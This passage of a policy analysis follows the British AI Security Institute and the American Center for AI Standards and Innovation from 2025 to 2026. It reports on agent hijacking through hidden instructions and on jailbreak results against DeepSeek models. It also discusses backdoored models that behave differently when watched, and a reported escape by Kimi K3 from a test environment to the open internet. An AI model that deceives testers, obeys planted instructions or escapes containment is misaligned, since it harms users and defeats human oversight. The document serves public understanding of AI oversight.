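A separate study of ordinary chatbot use was more encouraging. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equal to about 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran randomised trials comparing chatbots with internet searches, and both improved people's political knowledge by almost exactly the same amount. These results are compatible with the experiments in Science, which tested what a model can do when someone sets it up to persuade, because people in the trials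 were looking for information. Staff noted that other researchers had reached less reassuring results on misinformation.

The institute also studied emotional dependence. In a survey of 2,028 people matched to the British census, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. When the companion service Character.AI went down, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many users described symptoms like those of withdrawal.

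Little of this is national security in the usual sense. In the agenda, the AI Security Institute justified the work on human influence partly by linking it to other risks. It said that large-scale manipulation could cause social instability and help criminals trick people during a cyberattack, and that the ability to deceive people is a "critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". These links are plausible, and they let researchers study a question about democracy and wellbeing inside a security institute.

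The societal resilience team's remit is harder to describe as security. The AI Security Institute says it set up the team in response to problems such as chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools. The agenda also lists overreliance on AI, unstable markets and threats to the economy from changes in the job market. By the December 2025 overview, staff had narrowed the scope to effects "closely coupled with capability progress", leaving out broader economic and environmental ones.

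### What is missing

The agenda's research areas do not include bias and discrimination, and the December 2025 overview reports no tests for them. The institute still works on two of the societal impacts that the founding paper listed in 2023, manipulation and effects on democracy. Privacy comes up only in passing, for example in a plan to test whether models can manipulate people into revealing personal information.

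Ministers had said bias was not the institute's concern, which is a more likely reason for the gap in its published research than secrecy. Staff withhold methods that could help someone build a weapon, but a test of whether a model marks down women's job applications carries no such danger. Still, the institute does not publish everything, so the gap does not prove that nobody there studies bias.

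Bias was a low priority even before the renaming, and the institute's autumn 2024 research page did not list it among the main subjects. The institute therefore seems to have dropped a plan to study bias more than an established line of research. It has early access to the most advanced models but does not appear to use that access to check them for discrimination.

The institute's work on persuasion shows that the word "security" did not by itself force this outcome. Staff could have made a similar case for studying bias, for instance by arguing that a model that treats groups unequally could damage trust in public services, but ministers had ruled out bias by name and had not ruled out persuasion.

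### Loss of control in official language

For more than a year after the renaming, ministers said little about loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how Kyle's former department defined it and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan's written answer from March, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), began with a description instead of a definition. He wrote that AI models could pose new risks by "behaving in unintended or unforeseen ways" and that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously. Both statements come almost word for word from the institute's December overview.

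The AI Security Institute's alignment team had come closer to a definition in a May 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. It described the institute's concern as AI systems that are not under human control and that pursue, by themselves, a course of action that could lead to "egregious harm". This is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control.

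On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that July. He had them publish the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that this had brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, much closer in recent months. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable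 systems".

The alignment team had already made much the same technical judgement about safety methods in May 2025, as a premise for researchers. Since then, the directors had changed their view of how soon it would matter. They now gave the judgement as advice to a prime minister, who repeated it in public.

Burnham did so on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, whose members chair other House of Commons committees. "Humans must always retain control over AI systems," he said, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to conclude while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four guardrails:

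- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first of these is a plain-language description of alignment and human control, and the last is misuse. Loss of control had become the lead topic by the end of 2026. In 2023 the government had called a complete loss of control the most unlikely of the risks, and the February 2025 press release announcing the new name did not mention loss of control at all.

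Burnham used the older term when he said that the compact would be about "AI safety", and his office promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda. Two months earlier, the Cabinet Office had used "AI safety and security" as a single phrase in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute had never stopped using the word "safety" either, and its agenda describes it as the largest government team for "AI safety and security research".

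The measures Burnham announced for Britain were mostly about security in the narrower sense. Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and backed a bill that would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. He proposed no law on loss of control, but he asked companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and said it would publish details of new international standards.

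### Money, staff and access to models

The British institute is well funded for a body of its kind. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which would put it at roughly $80 million a year. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this the institute would receive.

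The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) called the institute's testing team the biggest of any state-backed AI body. Its leadership has changed. Less than a year after Beaumont's 2025 review, De Zoete and Burnikell were signing as directors. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who had helped build the research programme, stepped back for personal reasons at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair.

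The institute is still legally part of a government department and has no statute of its own. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It depends on companies' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation.

For a while, the institute seemed able to rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen.

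The institute itself lost access to new models that September and regained it after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished reviewing them. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times also reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons.

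Even a seventeen-day delay could matter, because the institute does much of its most useful work before a release, when a company can still fix what testers find. With a delay that long, the public could get a model before the institute does.

### Is the institute fit for purpose?

By October 2026 this question had appeared in a headline in Parliament's magazine. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

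Some of those calls come from Parliament. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties joined a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems while Keir Starmer was prime minister. The non-profit Control AI organised the campaign and urged Starmer to show independence from Washington. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Labour has already promised such rules. Its 2024 manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie concedes that the case for them rested largely on hypothetical abilities at the time, but thinks Mythos has settled it by finding thousands of unknown security flaws.

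Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different remedy. They consider the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Because it can no longer count on early access, they want it to rely less on testing before release. It could help British firms that check AI systems become trusted suppliers. It could also build on Inspect, its free testing software, which other national institutes already use, and research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. They acknowledge that supporting an industry would go beyond the remit of a security research body, so ministers would have to widen that remit deliberately.

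They also warn the institute against becoming a research funder, since that could overstretch its technical staff. If the institute took this advice literally, it would have to give up the Alignment Project, and with it a large part of its support for research on loss of control, just as its directors were telling the prime minister that existing methods may not be adequate.

The two remedies address different weaknesses. A law could require companies to let the institute test a model before selling it in Britain. That would help if a company refused for its own reasons, but much less if the American government told it to refuse, because the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments and might keep the model out of Britain instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's plan would make the institute useful even without early access, but Britain would know less about the newest models.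 Burnham's third guardrail, under which independent experts can check how developers manage their risks, depends on early access. His proposed compact might secure that access if the United States signed, but Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

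## The United States replaces its AI Safety Institute, June 2025

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new mandate kept the institute's tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and added work on foreign AI systems. In October 2024 the Biden administration had also told the institute to test for AI systems that act autonomously, but the new mandate left this out.

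### The institute's last months

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump signed his own (Federal Register, 2025). It made "global AI dominance" American policy and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The order left the institute open but put much of its work under review.

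Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. Dastin reported for Reuters that under Kelly the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The American delegation to the Paris summit that month included nobody from the institute.

Soon afterwards, news organisations reported that the government was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, explained that this could be fatal to the institute because the cuts targeted people still on probation. Probation usually lasts a year, and the institute was so new that most of its staff had not completed it. In the end the institute narrowly avoided major cuts, although NIST lost dozens of people.

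At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick did not sound as if he wanted to close the institute. He praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, like the one NIST uses for cybersecurity, with standards that the rest of the world would follow. In March a group of organisations wrote to him in support of NIST's AI work. Their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), noted that this work had begun in Trump's first term, which gave Lutnick a reason to keep it that had nothing to do with Biden.

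### New terms for NIST's research partners

NIST also rewrote its agreement with the institute's research consortium, a group of outside organisations that help it develop ways to measure AI. WIRED reported the change in March 2025, in an article that EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from, and asked one working group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

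NIST had stopped asking for people who knew about fairness and had given its partners a different priority, but it had not banned the three terms, and members could still study fairness. One researcher, who feared reprisals and asked WIRED for anonymity, expected the change to leave algorithms that discriminate by income or other characteristics unchecked.

Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit in the consortium, said the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". The wording supports her claim, because Trump's January order also lists human flourishing and economic competitiveness as aims, in that order. She thought the institute had needed to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether White House staff were involved, or whether the new terms would change what most researchers did. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's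 US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

NIST has since renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and amended the agreement again. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, members may publicly describe the consortium's purpose only with a set text about promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The 2023 text was about trustworthy AI and its responsible use. One of the consortium's six planned groups still has "bias" in its title, though that group's purpose is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts.

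### A late change of name

On 29 May, five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included "safety". One of its sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before.

Lutnick explained his choice at a black-tie gala in Washington on 3 June. According to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*, he said that "AI safety is sort of an opinion-based model," whereas Commerce was "the standards department" and had set the "gold standard" in cybersecurity. *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), published by the gala's host, the Washington AI Network, quotes him describing the center as a place people would go voluntarily. The network also wrote that Trump was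 closing the old institute, while Lutnick's department spoke of reforming it.

His contrast between opinion and standards is too simple. The institute had made science one of its founding principles, and a safety standard depends partly on opinion, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### What the new mandate keeps, adds and leaves out

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the mandate. The best comparison is a national security memorandum from October 2024, in which the Biden White House gave the institute a detailed list of tasks.

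| Subject | Institute's tasks, October 2024 | Center's tasks, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main government contact for AI developers | Included | Included |
| Voluntary, unclassified testing | Before and after release | Included, with no mention of timing |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Included | Included |
| Guidance for developers | On safety, security and trustworthiness | On security |
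| Autonomous systems | Included | Absent |
| Privacy, discrimination and civil rights | Included where appropriate | Absent |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Absent | Included |
| Opposing foreign regulation | Absent | Included |
| American dominance of standards | Absent | Included |

Some of the wording in Lutnick's statement is nearly identical to the memorandum's. Both make the body the "primary" point of contact between government and industry, and both list cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons in that order. Whoever drafted the statement probably consulted the memorandum. Neither document makes the body responsible for nuclear risks, which the memorandum assigned to the Department of Energy, so the 2025 statement did not remove them from its remit. The center still has to work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on evaluations.

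These inherited tasks changed in small but consistent ways. When NIST announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it described joint research on "capabilities and safety risks". Lutnick's department described the center's work with companies as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". The memorandum had called for tests before a model's release, but the department did not specify when tests should take place.

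Most of the new tasks concern other countries. The center must assess how capable adversaries' AI systems are, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It must also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Some of this is familiar testing, but assessing the state of competition is closer to economic intelligence.

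The center's international duties are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The old institute worked with its British counterpart and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, talked to allies about a level playing field for companies that operate globally. Opposing other countries' rules is a different job, and it can make the center's testing less credible. If the center finds that a Chinese model is insecure, a foreign government has some reason to discount the result, because the center also has orders to promote American technology.

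The word "safety" now appears only in the institute's old name. In his memorandum, Biden had listed "system autonomy" among the risks to test before release and told the institute to check whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models. These were the institute's clearest instructions on anything close to loss of control, more explicit than its founding documents, and Lutnick's department repeated none of them.

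Societal harms are missing as well. The memorandum had called for tests, where appropriate, for discrimination, bias, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression, and for guidance on the use of models to harass or impersonate people. Lutnick complained about censorship in June, so it is odd that his department dropped the item on free expression. In Britain, Kyle had at least named other programmes that would handle bias, whereas Lutnick's department named none.

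Some of these omissions may only reflect that a press statement is much shorter than a presidential memorandum. The department also introduced its three risks with "such as", so staff could still test for others. But they would have to justify testing for autonomy themselves, which they had previously been instructed to do.

### "Demonstrable risks"

The center is to "focus on demonstrable risks" when it evaluates American companies' models, but the department did not define the phrase. It very likely covers risks that have not yet led to disaster, because the examples include biological and chemical weapons, and as of June 2025 no publicly known attack with either had depended on AI.

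More plausibly, a risk is demonstrable if testers can show that a model has the abilities needed to cause the harm. For example, they might give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it can break in. Parts of loss of control are demonstrable in this sense too, since the British institute's self-replication tests provide the same kind of evidence. The department's choice of examples therefore does more to exclude loss of control than the word "demonstrable" does.

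The word "demonstrable" matters more for hazards that tests can show only in part. A model that can copy itself in a laboratory may never try to do so elsewhere, and one that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Nobody can demonstrate an irreversible loss of control in advance, so an evaluator who took "demonstrable" strictly could set that risk aside. The lack of good tests might then persist, because a body that concentrates on demonstrable risks has little reason to develop tests for risks that cannot yet be demonstrated.

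If a risk were demonstrable only when experts agreed on how to measure it, all the risks that the department did name would also be excluded. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed federal framework for AI, points out that loss of control has no agreed evaluation method, but neither do cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and used it to run "x-risk evals", meaning tests for threats to humanity's existence, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to go back to measurement science and standards, after which industry could run "all the evals that they ever imagined". The department therefore probably chose "demonstrable" partly to keep existential risk out of the center's mandate. Kratsios's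 preference for standards over testing fits the rest of the mandate less well, since four of its six clauses assign evaluations to the center.

In national security planning, governments prepare for attacks that nobody has yet carried out. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, treat loss of control the same way, as a future threat to national security and society that officials can start preparing for now. They cite a California law and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as signs that American lawmakers are paying more attention to it. A government that cared only about national security could therefore still include loss of control among the risks it works on.

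### Hidden behaviour in foreign models

One clause in the mandate does describe AI systems that conceal harmful behaviour. When the center examines adversaries' systems, it is to consider "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, then does something an attacker has trained it to do.

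Tests for backdoors overlap with tests for misalignment, because either kind of model might behave well while people are watching and differently when they are not. Testers can look for both problems by comparing a model's behaviour across many situations or examining its internal workings. A team that learned to find backdoors in Chinese models could use much the same methods on American ones.

The clause covers only adversaries' systems, and its reference to foreign influence suggests that the drafters had in mind behaviour that somebody planted. It would not apply if an American company's model learned by itself to deceive its developers. The 2024 memorandum covered autonomous malicious behaviour in frontier models, whoever made them.

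A deceptive American model could more reasonably fall under other parts of the mandate. The department wrote in its introduction that it would identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the clause on voluntary agreements covers any capability that may endanger national security. Staff would have to present deception as a security threat, as the British institute does with loss of control, and the company would have to agree to the test.

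### Security in the mandate but not in the name

Most of the mandate concerns security, so Lutnick could easily have copied the British name. In his remarks at the gala, he described standards as his department's strength, which explains why he chose that word. "Innovation" signals to companies that the center supports them.

The division of work between American agencies probably mattered too. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, already had an AI Security Center, which Biden's memorandum put in charge of classified cyber tests. The Commerce Department's body did unclassified work and depended on companies to volunteer their models. A second "AI security" centre would have caused confusion and might have made some companies warier of taking part.

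Kyle and Lutnick both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes. Kyle replaced it with "security", which refers to protection from threats, and argued that this protection would help the economy grow. Lutnick chose "standards" and "innovation" to express an economic aim and left the threats to the center's mandate. The British institute has since been able to stretch "security" to cover AI systems that escape human control. The American center's name neither includes nor excludes that risk, so its scope depends almost entirely on which threats officials list.

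Lutnick's statements about security are hard to reconcile. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". The following day, Carvao (2025), a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this "somewhat contradictory".

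Lutnick did not say which regulations or what censorship he meant. On the most charitable reading, he objected to binding rules and wanted voluntary standards instead. That position is coherent, but it does not describe a change at the institute, whose testing was already voluntary. Voluntary standards also cannot "ensure" that anything remains secure, because companies can ignore them. To keep that promise, the center would need powers that Lutnick said he did not want it to have.

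### Continuity or a change of priorities?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models. He had been similarly relaxed about the British renaming in February, when he said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

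Carson had reason to be relieved. In February he had called the threatened cuts at NIST "a gift to China", and for a while it had seemed that the institute might not survive. An advocate who wants the testing to continue also benefits from describing it as settled policy with bipartisan support.

Carvão became more critical over the month. On 4 June he saw a continued commitment to standards, but with the emphasis moved from safety to "secure innovation". By 3 July, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, described a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". They accepted that a focus on security is easier to measure, but thought it might be too narrow to address long-term or catastrophic risks. They asked the center to preserve long-term safety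 research and to be open about how it sets standards. Oduro (2025), of the research institute Data & Society, placed the change among a series of policies that suited the technology industry.

Some of the evidence from Carvão and colleagues only weakly supports their conclusion. They treat the center as a step toward the "front door" to the government that OpenAI had asked the institute to become in March, but Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the main point of contact for AI developers. They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's plans for AI. Nearly 94% of civil society respondents concentrated on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer restrictions. This shows a divide between the groups, but the commenters are not a representative sample of the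 public, and the consultation was about AI policy in general.

Neither Carson nor Carvão and colleagues made a comparison with the October 2024 memorandum, though it would have helped both sides. Carson is right about misuse, where the tasks carried over almost word for word. Carvão and colleagues are right about the center's purpose, but the deleted instructions on autonomy and discrimination would have supported their case better than Lutnick's rhetoric. On loss of control, the mandate, at least, is better read as a change of priorities.

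Carson thought Congress should next give the center "sufficient resources and authority". Before the announcement, Axios had written that spending on NIST would be a key sign of the administration's priorities. Trump had proposed cuts across the federal government, including at NIST, but ARI noted that his budget outline would maintain funding for AI research.

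## What the American center has done since June 2025

Seven weeks after Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the White House gave it a much longer list of tasks. The center has since run dozens of evaluations and published detailed reports on Chinese models. It has also lost two directors, and in June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports.

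### The AI Action Plan

The White House set out the new tasks on 23 July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan, whose text AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The center had a part in more than a dozen of them. Among other things, it was to:

- test frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that know about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
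- check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party;
- help AI companies guard against hackers and insiders, and help write security standards for data centres;
- publish guidance so that federal agencies could evaluate AI for themselves;
- help incident response teams prepare for AI failures;
- support research on interpretability, control and robustness.

The plan added radiological and nuclear weapons to the cyber, biological and chemical risks named in the June mandate. It also added a research programme that included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This programme is the part of the plan closest to the old safety agenda. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, was to lead it, with help from the center and the National Science Foundation.

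America's AI Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It says this makes the systems' behavior hard to predict, and so makes them hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Researchers who worry about misalignment want much the same breakthroughs in understanding models, but because a model could hide a harmful aim from people who cannot inspect its reasoning. The passage does not mention that possibility. Where the plan assigns the center its tests of Chinese models, it uses "alignment" to mean agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points".

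The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, counted the work on interpretability and control among the plan's promising parts. But in early December 2026, none of the summaries in NIST's public list of the center's work mentioned interpretability.

### How "bias" came to mean ideology

The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. FAS objected that removing the references to diversity and climate change would weaken the country's ability to lead on pressing social problems. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that organisations relying on the framework might have to supplement it if they still wanted to protect against the risks it no longer mentioned.

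The plan did not tell NIST to delete the word "bias", but the White House was now using it in a new sense, to mean ideological bias. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), President Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The plan also called for government contracts to go only to developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias".

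In 2023, when the White House asked the old institute for guidance on algorithmic discrimination, bias mostly meant that a system treated some people worse than others. A tester could look for it by submitting two job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. By July 2025, bias in federal policy mostly meant that a developer had built political opinions into a model's answers. To test for that, a tester has to decide what a neutral answer to a contested question would be.

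The two meanings of "bias" can conflict. A developer might adjust a hiring tool so that it stops marking down women's applications. That would reduce bias in the older sense, but an official who suspected what the plan calls "social engineering agendas" might consider the adjustment biased.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The center tested for political slant in its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and the center built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

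| Subject | Main finding | Would a safety institute have reported it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and cyber skill | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Yes, at least for cyber |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less for similar performance | Probably not |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | Yes |
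| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Yes |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives | Possibly, as misinformation |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January | Probably not |

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows it instead of the user's request. In the center's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. The center also used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, so the company's other models presumably did no better.

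These security results would fit into a report by the British institute. The findings on cost and adoption are closer to market research, and they follow from the center's orders to assess foreign adoption and international competition.

The political test is harder to classify. It used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. An AI safety institute might well study whether models spread falsehoods, but it would have less reason to focus on one government's falsehoods. The test could show that a model favoured Beijing's account of events, but not whether an American model had some other slant. The center was also counting "inaccurate and misleading" answers two months after the White House had told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework.

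None of the main findings concerns loss of control. The center did not report whether any of the seven models would deceive its developers or resist being switched off.

The cost finding is weaker than it looks because it depends on a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's main model. Lutnick also went further than his staff's results when he said the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", since the center had tested only one foreign company's models. The results are a good reason not to give DeepSeek's models access to a company's email, but they aren't evidence about models from other foreign developers, such as French ones.

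### Later evaluations

The center's later reports include findings less favorable to American companies. In May 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the center also found the model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, its most cost-competitive American rival. DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark. The center has orders to promote American technology, so publishing this result is some evidence that its staff report what they find.

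CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was similarly even-handed about the Chinese company's model. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But in ten tests, it never refused to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

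Some of the gap in safeguards may come from how the center ran these tests. Staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers but used the public versions of the American models, including any extra filters the companies had added. CAISI acknowledged that testing Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is still useful because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without such filters, or remove its safeguards altogether.

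In July 2026 the center and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself "when directed to do so".

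That condition limits the finding to misuse. The following month, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party. The skills the center measures are therefore relevant to loss of control too, even if its reports present them as help for an attacker.

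In May 2026 the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. It had also kept and expanded the old institute's taskforce for testing AI for national security risks with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, among others. The center also writes technical guidance, including a draft on automated benchmark tests that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for public comment in early 2026.

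### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave much of the responsibility for testing frontier models to other agencies. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, at first giving it only to selected organisations so that they could look for security flaws. The order's text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which AI developers could:

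- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

This part of the order does not allow the government to require a licence or approval before a release. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House withdrew it after companies complained of overregulation.

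The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the testing. The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. But Trump did not name the center, although Lutnick had made it the industry's main contact for testing a year earlier.

The order treats frontier AI almost entirely as a cybersecurity matter. A classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" determines whether a model is covered. A model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen or for resisting shutdown. Most other provisions deal with protecting government networks, finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

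The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing "an apparent shift" from AI safety to AI security. It warned that the order's voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, or if 30 days were too short to identify the risks. It also noted that the order relied on existing funds.

Three days later Trump did address control, in a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. It requires the AI systems that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". As in the Action Plan's passage on interpretability, the White House wanted controllable AI for military and intelligence use, but it did not make controllability part of the test for models that companies sell to other customers.

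### The pause in public reports

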